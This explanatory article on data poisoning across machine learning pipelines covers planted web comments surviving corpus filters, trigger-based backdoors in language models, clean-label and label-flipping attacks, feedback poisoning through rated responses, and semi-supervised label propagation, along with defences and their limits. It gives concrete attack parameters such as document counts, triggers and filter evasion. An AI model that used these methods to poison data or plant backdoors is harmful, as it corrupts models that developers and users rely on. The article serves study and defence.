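# Where to check for manipulated data in a machine learning pipeline

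## The pipeline, manipulated data and integrity checks

A data pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns collected data into a trained and running machine learning model. The model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by programmers, so a person who can change the examples can change the behaviour. Manipulated data is data that someone altered or planted for that purpose. Accidental errors, such as a mistyped date or a photograph filed under the wrong name, can also cause a model to make mistakes, but nobody chose them for their effect or tried to hide them.

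Developers can filter data before training, record where it came from, or test and monitor the finished model. The right choice for a given system depends on what happens to the data on its way into the model and who can alter it along the way.

### A web page and a photograph

Imagine a page on a small gardening site, with an article about pests, a photograph of a beetle and a comment box underneath.

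The page enters the pipeline when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies it into an archive. Many language model developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of this kind. Extraction software then strips away menus and layout and keeps the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, reconstruct the next stage, filtering, from the steps behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language filter keeps pages that are probably English. A quality classifier, a small model, scores documents, and the pipeline keeps those that pass a threshold that varies by topic. Other software removes duplicates. Graf and colleagues studied comment boxes because these let strangers add text to other people's pages.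 They estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page has roughly a 0.13% chance of getting that comment into the training corpus.

Curators of image datasets often publish a list of web addresses instead of the images themselves, and each developer downloads the files later. By then, the image at an address may differ from the one the curator saw.

Both items then go through labelling and enrichment. A label is a judgement that a person or a program attaches to an item, such as "ladybird" for the photograph or "reference material" for the article. It is either for the model to reproduce or for the pipeline to sort by. Enrichment is anything else the pipeline adds or rewrites after collection, such as a machine-written caption, a topic tag, a quality score or a paraphrase of the text. The pipeline stores the results until a training run.

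Training a language model usually takes several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of barely vetted text, which includes the gardening page. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example answers, and developers often follow that with training on people's comparisons between answers. Developers then evaluate the model on test questions and put it into use. At that point the gardening page may enter the pipeline again, as a source the model looks up while answering a question. Developers also collect users' prompts, ratings and corrections, and train the next version on some of them.

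The table below lists who could manipulate data at each stage. It draws mainly on two government publications. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sets out the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *AI Data Security* (2025) is guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US and abroad.

| Stage | Who can write to it |
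|---|---|
| Collection | Site owners, commenters, wiki editors, buyers of expired web addresses, outside curators |
| Extraction and filtering | The developer's engineers and the suppliers of their tools |
| Labelling | Contractors, volunteers, users who submit examples, outside labelling services |
| Enrichment | Suppliers of metadata and of the models that write captions or scores |
| Storage | Staff with access, and intruders |
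| Training | Engineers who control the code, and suppliers of ready-made base models |
| Evaluation | Anyone able to alter the test data |
| Use | Users, and anyone who controls a document that the system reads |
| Feedback | Any user whose input the developer keeps |

Outsiders can reach both ends of the pipeline but mostly not the middle. The attackers in the first row don't have to break into anything. Someone who buys an expired web address controls whatever a dataset's list still points to there. According to NSA guidance, buying enough addresses for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, so an editor can make a malicious change shortly before a snapshot and have it copied before anyone reverts it. The same guidance cites an estimate that attackers could reach as much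 as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means putting manipulated data into a model's training data. Some attackers only want to make the model worse overall, and developers can usually spot that in their ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor, which is a behaviour learned from poisoned data, is harder to notice because it appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger.

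Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 image experiment. The attackers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels to a class of the attackers' choosing. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. Later researchers fooled face recognition with sunglasses and earrings as triggers. In text, the trigger may be a rare string of characters that the attacker has to get into the input. It may also be ordinary text that the victim's own request would supply. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing a company's name.

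The patch attack depended on false labels, so a reviewer could have caught it by comparing pictures with labels. Clean-label poisoning leaves no such mismatch. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a language model treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. For the false-label version, they marked sentences hostile to the name as positive. For the clean-label version, they searched for sentences that really were positive, such as "I found the characters a bit bland, but James Bond saved it as always", and kept the correct label. They manipulated the data through their choice of sentences, favouring lukewarm ones that repeated the name so that the model would learn to associate the name with the positive label. In their experiments, as few as 100 poisoned examples could be enough, and the model's accuracy on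 ordinary inputs did not drop.

Clean-label attacks typically need more examples than attacks with false labels, but they get past a human inspector and still work if the developer discards the submitted labels and assigns new ones. They also suit attackers who don't control the labels, such as someone who uploads files to a malware database where antivirus software assigns them.

### Documents that a system only looks up

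Manipulated documents can mislead a system that was never trained on them. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker who controls one of those documents can influence the answer directly. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this "resource control" from "training data control". The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five planted documents per target question.

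The routes differ most in how long the damage lasts. If the only problem is a retrieved document, deleting it from the collection fixes it. Poisoning changes the model itself, so deleting the page after training doesn't undo the damage, and the developer may have to retrain. The two can also work together, since a retrieved page can contain the trigger for a backdoor that the model acquired in training.

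### Five properties that people confuse

Suppose a pesticide maker publishes a digitally signed report on its own website stating that a product is harmless to bees. The report is clear and well organised, but the company knows that its central claim is false.

| Property | Question | The pesticide report |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Is the item unchanged since a given moment? | Yes, it matches the file as published |
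| Authenticity | Does it come from the stated source? | Yes, the signature is the company's |
| Provenance | Is there a record of its origin and handling? | Yes, a complete one |
| Quality | Is it well made and useful as text? | Yes, a quality classifier would score it highly |
| Truth | Are its claims correct? | No |

A developer could run four sound checks on this report, get four passes and still train a model on a falsehood. Official definitions do not always separate the properties clearly. The NSA's guidance uses the US intelligence agencies' definition of data integrity, which covers trust based on provenance and lineage, but adds a narrower definition for data in transit, which requires only that the data has not changed unexpectedly. A reader could easily assume that data meeting the narrower definition also meets the broader one. The guidance is more careful about content credentials,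 which are signed records attached to media files. It warns that they do not establish whether the content is true.

Integrity in the narrow sense also depends on when the baseline is set. If a curator computes a digital fingerprint of the beetle photograph after an attacker has replaced it, the attacker's version will pass every later comparison.

Data can also have other combinations of these properties. An anonymous comment on the gardening page may be correct about beetles but have no meaningful provenance. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the released FineWeb corpus contains a page of nonsense generated by a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of such text. FineWeb's language filter had scored the page as English with a confidence of 0.985. That score was reasonable, since the filter identifies the language of a page and doesn't assess whether its sentences mean anything.

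Even all five together do not rule out manipulation. A real user can submit a hundred well-written, correctly labelled items praising one name from a real account. Each item passes, but the set as a whole is still poisoned. Manipulated data is defined partly by its purpose, which is seldom visible in a single item.

### What makes an integrity check

Despite its name, an integrity check can test any of these properties. It is defined by a place in the pipeline, a test, and a stated action when an item, a dataset or a model fails, and the action distinguishes it from a measurement.

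The NSA's guidance gives several examples of checks and what happens when data fails them. At download, the developer compares each file with the fingerprint that the curator published and discards any file that does not match. While a dataset is in circulation, its curator periodically downloads the listed items again and removes changed ones or flags them for review. Before a training run, the developer verifies the certificate of the database that holds the data. If verification fails, the run stops and an audit begins. A developer can also take milder action, such as quarantining an item until someone has looked at it, down-weighting it so it counts less in training, or letting it through and sending an alert.

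Two numbers describe how well a test separates manipulated items from clean ones. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of manipulated items that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Most tests produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off. A stricter cut-off flags more items, which generally raises both rates. A detection rate is therefore of little use without its false positive rate, because a test could detect 100% of manipulated items by flagging everything.

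The number of false positives a developer can tolerate depends on the action a check triggers. Discarding 1% of a huge web corpus by mistake may do little harm. Sending the same 1% to human reviewers could give them millions of documents to read, and even one false alarm that stops a training run is expensive.

### Why small amounts matter

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, typically assuming that an attacker controlled 0.1% of it. Under that assumption, large models are somewhat harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker has to plant more poisoned text.

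Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every setting three times, for 72 models in all.

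Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure it, the researchers had the models continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable each successive token is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

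The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 and 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this backdoor could lie anywhere in that range.

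In two further experiments, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than their share of the training data. One experiment taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The other fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, with the amount of clean data ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The figure of 250 is much less general. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the team chose gibberish partly because it can be measured straight after pretraining. It also says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex aims, such as planting flaws in code, which earlier work found harder to achieve. Souly and colleagues did not assess whether such backdoors survive realistic later training, but in their language-switching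 experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu and colleagues later tried one of the harder aims, a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. The backdoor could survive clean fine-tuning, but when the trigger was a rare string, a few thousand planted documents had only a faint effect, in a single run, and far larger amounts still failed on most prompts. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues measured their backdoor after the later training stages. Still, the figure of 250 documents seems to apply to easy backdoors rather than to backdoors in general.

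Even so, counts of this order make any check difficult. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so a reviewer would read more than 4,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one. About 25 poisoned documents get through. That is well under the 100 that failed to produce the gibberish backdoor, so the filter works against that attack.

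An attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents instead, and 250 will get through. At a detection rate of 99%, the attacker needs 25,000 to get the same number through. Better detection forces the attacker to plant more documents but never makes the attack impossible, and the extra documents are needed only while the attacker cannot tell which ones the filter will catch. Graf and colleagues assume the attacker can run publicly released filtering tools on a text before posting it.

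## How much planted text survives ordinary processing

Ordinary processing discards most of what a crawler collects, including any text planted on the discarded pages, although nobody designed the steps to catch manipulation. Graf and colleagues estimated that a planted comment still has a 0.13% chance of getting through.

### From comment box to training corpus

Their estimate multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

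*chance of inclusion = chance that an outsider can write to the page × chance that crawling and extraction capture the text × chance that the page passes curation*

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming users, they worked with saved pages instead of posting on live sites. They replaced the real comments with short question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters behind Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5% passed every filter. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13%.

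The table splits the last factor into its three filters and follows 100,000 randomly chosen pages through the process.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

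The planted words made little difference to these results. With the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed the filters, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from the swap. The filters score a page as a whole, and a 37-word comment is a small part of a web document in Dolma 3, which averages roughly 840 tokens based on totals in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models trained on that corpus. The researchers also had a language model reword comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but survival did not rise significantly. One of those comments said that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page scored almost 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

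Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with the share of Dolma 3 documents that come from Wikipedia, the target of earlier poisoning research, which is 0.067%. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after processing. According to *Olmo 3*, rules and language filters alone cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.8 billion, or about 15,400 of every 100,000. The 284 pages in the table would be nearly 2% of those 15,400, so the comparison probably understates how much of the corpus strangers can write to. It also assumes a comment on every available page, which no attacker could manage. At 0.13% per attempt, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor.

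The 3.4% is the least certain of the three factors. It counts pages that display comments, and many of those don't accept comments from strangers. In the researchers' breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, allowed posts without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the estimate would fall to 0.03%. Spam filters and moderators would lower it further, but they can't be detected from a saved copy of a page. The estimate can also be too low, because only the last two factors apply to an attacker who targets only pages with comments, and those multiply to about 4%.

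### Other pipelines give other answers

The 5.5% comes from a single open pipeline, and small technical choices can change which pages survive. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same curation steps on text from three extraction programs. Of the pages that survived with any of the programs, 61% survived with only one. The paper suggests pooling the results to get more training text, which would also give a planted comment three chances to get through.

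*Anti-AI in the Wild* ran text collected from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent writing with deliberate errors, through reconstructions of the pipelines behind three open corpora. The survival rate was 0.1% for DCLM, 13.0% for FineWeb and 50.8% for C4. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused most of the removals. It removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate, so the text's format triggered it, not the errors. The paper also tested three published sets of poisoned examples against clean versions of the same items, and the survival rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

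Developers may also have reason to filter less in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that a large enough model, trained for long enough, did better on unfiltered Common Crawl text than on filtered versions. If a developer dropped its filters, a planted comment's chance of inclusion would rise from 0.13% to 2.4%.

### Why advertisements don't get through

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements almost never reach the text of a corpus, although they look like an easier way to plant text than comments because anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running its scripts, but most advertisements appear only after a script has auctioned the space. Among more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

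Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most ad slots now filled, but 75.9% held a frame from another site, which browsers keep separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. It was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code.

Real propaganda has failed for the same reason. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by a research group at the Atlantic Council, covers Glassbridge, a network of sites that republish Chinese state media. Those sites load their articles with scripts, so the archived pages that the auditors checked did not contain the article text. Press releases on the same sites are in the page itself, however, and the open model Llama 3.1 405B completed one almost word for word when given its opening.

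An operation that owns its sites can publish text directly instead of planting it in comment boxes. The audit found 37 English-language articles from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. But archived pages don't necessarily end up in a model's training data. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a Russian site called Reliable Russian News, and the auditors could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

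### What rewriting keeps and removes

Many pipelines now use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a model paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia, so that a new model could learn the same information from cleaner prose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a later corpus that scaled the approach to 6.3 trillion tokens.

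Graf and colleagues tested how paraphrasing affects planted text. They inserted four kinds into pages that had already passed the filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph.

| Planted text | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| A trigger string attached to a harmful request and answer | 6.7% |
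| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% |

The planted claim usually survived paraphrasing, which changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. The trigger strings and random characters had no meaning to preserve, and the model dropped or altered them. The harmful exchanges contained both meaningful content and a trigger. Their content survived in 70.0% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so rewriting mostly destroyed the backdoor but left the harmful text in the training data.

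A processing step removes manipulated data only if the manipulation changes something the step acts on. Extraction selects text by its position on the page, so it removes advertisements and keeps comments. Rules about symbols can remove gibberish, but they can't distinguish false sentences from true ones because both have the same proportion of letters.

Rewriting does not remove every trigger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examined a related step, in which a model generates new training examples from poisoned test questions. One trigger was parentheses around the answer options, and another was the topic of AI. After training on the generated examples, the attack success rates were 99.4% for the parentheses and 99.6% for the topic. Both triggers were part of the format or subject that a generator would normally reproduce.

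### How much the surviving text changes a model

Because claims survived best, Graf and colleagues tested whether planted claims could change a model's preferences. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in short exchanges that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. These exchanges made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens.

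The researchers scored each model on questions it had not seen in training. They compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would favour the attacker's choice about half the time. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, relative to a clean model of the same size. A base model has been through pretraining only.

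| Parameters | Base, 0.001% planted | Base, 0.1% planted | Fine-tuned, 0.001% planted | Fine-tuned, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, every base model shifted by about 19 to 21 points. At the lowest dose, the shift grew with model size. Larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more planted exchanges. At about 50 tokens per exchange, 0.001% is about 500 exchanges for the smallest model and 10,000 for the largest. Similar counts had similar effects. Roughly 5,000 exchanges shifted the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points and the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the count mattered more than the share, but the counts here are far larger than 250. At a success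 rate of 0.13% per attempt, placing 10,000 comments would take more than seven million attempts.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on ordinary chat and safety examples (instruction tuning), and most of the preference faded. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the largest kept less than 15%, dropping from +19.0 to +2.6. In the largest model, a hundredfold difference in dose no longer had a visible effect. With only 20 held-out questions for each pair of rivals, changes of two or three points may be noise.

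The largest model's shift also fell from +18.2 to −0.3 when the planted exchanges had no markers such as "Q:" and "A:". Rewriting had removed the question-and-answer layout from about half of the pages where the claim survived, so rewriting and fine-tuning together may weaken this kind of attack more than either does alone.

Other planted behaviours have lasted longer. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) devised the four attacks that Graf and colleagues adapted, and tested them on models of up to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. Three of the four, including the planted preferences, still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and further training on preferred answers. The agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived reinforcement learning. The fading that Graf and colleagues observed may therefore depend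 on their fine-tuning data or the type of attack. Their largest model is also tiny by commercial standards, so the trend across their five model sizes is weak evidence about frontier models.

### Proposed changes to the pipeline

Graf and colleagues suggest changes at three points but tested none of the changes. One point is extraction, where software could drop comments or filter them separately. The documentation for *HTML2Text*, the extraction function in the Resiliparse software they used, already lists a setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content. But dropping comments would also remove genuine discussion, including readers' corrections to the article.

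A developer could instead flag pages with open comment forms or give them less weight in training. The software then wouldn't have to find exactly where the comments begin and end, but when a page is given less weight, the article on it is too. Neither measure would affect an operation like Pravda, which publishes on its own sites.

The remaining proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added user text as higher risk. Honest comments are also new at some point, so the comparison can only pick out text for closer inspection. It would have to happen before near-duplicates are removed. At that step, the Dolma 3 pipeline keeps only the most recent copy in each group, which is the one most likely to contain a late addition, and discards the older copies needed for the comparison.

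## How labels lend authority to manipulated data

When a photograph from a gardening site enters a dataset labelled "ladybird", the label is a claim that may come from the site's owner, a contractor who glanced at the picture or an image classifier. The training program receives only the picture and the label. Unless the pipeline also records who or what made the claim and what information they had, later stages treat a careful judgement and a dishonest one alike.

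| Who labels | What the label records | What later stages may take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| The data's supplier | The supplier's own description | The description is correct |
| A paid annotator | An answer to the question on the screen | Someone examined the item independently |
| An automatic labeller | A resemblance to earlier items | The equivalent of a human check |
| A user | A click on "approve" | The response is good, and other people would want it |

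Developers often merge labels from several sources into one. *Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at Cisco that trains detectors for malicious prompts. For each item, the pipeline computes a "golden label" from the label the item came with, labels from several language models, matches with hand-written rules, and labels from staff. Cisco uses its labels both to train detectors and to decide whether a new version is safe to release, so a wrong label can cause an error in a detector and also keep the test from catching it. Cisco keeps the separate inputs in a table, so an engineer can trace a doubtful label back to its source, which would be impossible if the pipeline stored only the merged label.

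### Suppliers and paid annotators

A supplier who controls both an item and its label can label the item falsely, as Wan and colleagues did in one version of their attack. The developer can discard the supplied labels and pay people to write new ones, but it is usually cheaper to have annotators correct the existing labels, a practice called pre-annotation. The existing labels then influence the annotators who are supposed to check them.

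Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this influence with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, five people tagged each of 200 quotes from community discussions about health and vaccination. Some saw tags suggested by the language model GPT-4, and a control group did not. A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's tags in the control group, compared with 81% to 87% among people who saw the suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of suggested tags that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the software highlighted the suggestions in advance.

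The suggestions also changed what the dataset appeared to show. One tag, for people who based their vaccine decision on data, went from 4 quotes to 19. When the researchers graded GPT-4 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The annotators who saw the suggestions were no faster than the control group, but they felt more confident.

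Choosing a theme for a quote is a matter of opinion, so the new tags were not necessarily wrong. Other experiments used tasks with a correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested carbon emission figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a figure accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonus payments had no consistent effect.

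Expertise only partly protects people from wrong suggestions that appear to come from a trusted source. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

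None of these experiments involved an attacker, but they show that an attacker who controlled the suggested label would not have to bribe or deceive each annotator separately. The false label would also have a record of human review.

Annotators can also be the attackers. When developers train a language model on comparisons between two answers, an annotator labels one answer as better, and a dishonest annotator can reverse that label. *Every Thumbs-Up Can Become a Training Label* (Ivezic, 2026), an article by a security consultant, cites research in which attackers had nearly 100% success against safety training by reversing 0.3% of the comparisons. In other domains, the attackers mostly needed to reverse 1% to 10%.

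### Labels that the pipeline guesses

An attacker can get a false label into a pipeline without writing one. In semi-supervised learning, a classifier learns from a few labelled items, predicts labels for many unlabelled ones, and then trains on its own predictions as if someone had supplied them. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) shows how to exploit this loop.

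Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to call one particular picture of a dog a bird. The attacker finds a bird picture that is in the labelled set and uploads a series of blends between the two, starting with the bird and ending with the unaltered dog. The pipeline then does the rest:

1. The classifier learns from the labelled set that the first picture shows a bird, which is true.
2. The next picture is almost identical, so the classifier predicts "bird" for it too. Once its confidence is high enough (one method requires 95%), training treats the prediction as a label.
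3. Training on that picture makes the classifier more confident about the one after it, which then gets the same label.
4. The label passes along the series until it reaches the dog.

In one training run that Carlini tracked, the classifier recognised the starting picture after about ten passes through the data. The label reached the target after about 80 passes, through a series of guesses that were each reasonable given the one before.

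One test used a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures, 40 of them labelled. With 0.1% of the unlabelled pictures poisoned, or about 50, the attack worked in seven of eight attempts against the most accurate method. Across three datasets and three methods, the average success rate was 67% with 0.1% poisoned and 91% with 0.5% poisoned.

Carlini contrasts the 0.1% with clean-label attacks on fully labelled data, which needed 1% for the same goal. The comparison is rough, partly because 1% had been the customary budget for more than ten years and isn't a measured minimum. The 0.1% attack also assumes that the attacker knows at least one of the labelled pictures. When the attacker knew none of them, only about half of the attempts succeeded, even at 1%.

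More accurate methods were easier to attack. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three best methods but rarely against four older ones, which were right only about 60% of the time. When Carlini weakened the better methods, attacks on them succeeded less often. Carlini attributes this to better methods extracting more from unlabelled data, including the attacker's pictures. Improving accuracy by adding labelled examples did not make methods easier to attack. With 4,000 labels instead of 40, the attack's success rate fell from five in eight to one in eight against one method and stayed at seven in eight against the most accurate one.

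Carlini also tested a defence that tracks how predictions change during training. Poisoned pictures mostly influence each other's predicted labels, while an ordinary picture's label responds to many others, so the defence flags pictures whose predictions closely follow those of a few neighbours. When the attack had worked, the defence separated poisoned from clean pictures perfectly. When the attack had failed, it still found every poisoned picture but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean pictures that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates. The developer has to train twice, once to find the poisoned pictures and again without them, and Carlini expected later attacks to defeat the method.

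These older experiments used image classifiers with 1.4 million parameters, and Carlini could only predict that other kinds of training on unlabelled data would have similar weaknesses. Zhang, Souly and their colleagues have since poisoned language models through pretraining text, which has no labels. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, which is a reason not to treat 0.1% as a fixed threshold.

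Automatic labelling pipelines such as Cisco's now use language models that have already been trained. If such a model labels each item once, it does not learn from the attacker's series of items, so a label cannot spread along the series in the way Carlini described. It could spread if the developer retrained the model on its own labels.

### Users' ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a way around the restriction that users can't write the responses they rate. That restriction makes training on users' approvals and disapprovals look safer than accepting training data from strangers.

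An attacker invents an animal called a wag and tries to train the model to treat it as real. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, reply either that a wag is an African jungle animal or that no such species is known. The attacker then approves the first reply and disapproves of the second. The coin flip varies the replies, since approval can't reinforce a reply the model never gives and adds little to one it always gives. In a stronger version, the attacker adds the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the prompt, so that the model associates the approved reply with that question.

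The researchers simulated this feedback and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated responses, 10% of which came from the attacker. They then asked the model two-option questions without the coin instruction. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack, 51% after the basic version and 65% after the stronger one. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

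With two options, blind guessing would pick the false answer about half the time, so 51% means the basic attack stopped the model from favoring the correct answer but didn't make it favor the false one. Even 65% is a modest preference. In open-ended questions, the invented facts had no effect with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. An attacker who could write training examples directly got it into 93%.

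The attack worked better when it favoured something the model already knew how to do. The researchers rewarded code that switches off a security check on web connections, and the flaw then appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. Before the attack, the model chose false financial headlines in 34% of two-option questions. Including 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised that rate to 73%. Adding more ordinary feedback did little to weaken the effect.

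The training method may matter more than Hillel and colleagues suggest. Most of these results come from KTO, a method that learns from single approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, they report figures of 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones. These are far smaller than the KTO figures, although they call the effects comparable. They also did not test a commercial service, where the developer may screen feedback before using it.

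### What agreement is worth

A developer who doubts a label can ask other labellers to label the same example. Matching labels are stronger evidence that the label is correct if the labellers make their mistakes independently.

Suppose a labeller marks 80% of malicious files as malicious and also, by mistake, 20% of harmless ones. The label is four times likelier when it is true than when it is false, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. To update a belief, multiply the odds held beforehand by this ratio. If five such labellers all mark a file as malicious and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

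*4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4⁵ = 1,024*

If four of them copied the fifth, there was only one judgement and the ratio is still 4. The difference is large in practice. Suppose the odds of a file being malicious were 1 to 100 before anyone looked at it.

| How the five labels arose | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the file is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent judgements | 1,024 | 91% |
| Two independent judgements and three labellers sharing a third | 64 | 39% |
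| One judgement, copied four times | 4 | 4% |

Labellers can make the same mistake without copying each other, since a doctored picture may fool five people who have never met. The ratio of 4 also comes from ordinary files, so it may not apply to the unusual files an attacker chooses. If a disguised file gets the same label whether it is malicious or harmless, the ratio is 1, and even many matching labels give no evidence about which it is.

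Labelling rules written by experts have the same problem. In *Adversarial Label Learning*, Arachie and Huang (2018) give the example of a developer who uses obesity and high blood pressure to identify diabetic patients. Because the two often occur together, their agreement can look like independent confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. Arachie and Huang ask an expert for a limit on each rule's error rate, then train the classifier against the worst labels those limits allow. In a small illustration, adding two noisy copies of a rule did not change the result, whereas in a majority vote the copies could have outvoted the other rule. The method protects against redundant rules but still relies on the error limits, which a dishonest supplier of rules could misstate.

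### Copied verdicts in antivirus software

In one documented case, antivirus companies copied each other's verdicts on files. The service VirusTotal runs an uploaded file through dozens of antivirus products and displays their verdicts. Researchers use those verdicts to label malware datasets, and antivirus companies can see what their competitors have flagged.

Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, a post on the research blog of the antivirus company Kaspersky, describes two experiments. In the first, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to flag it falsely and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 products flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the experiment with 20 harmless files and falsely flagged ten of them. Within ten days, other companies' products were flagging all ten, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file.

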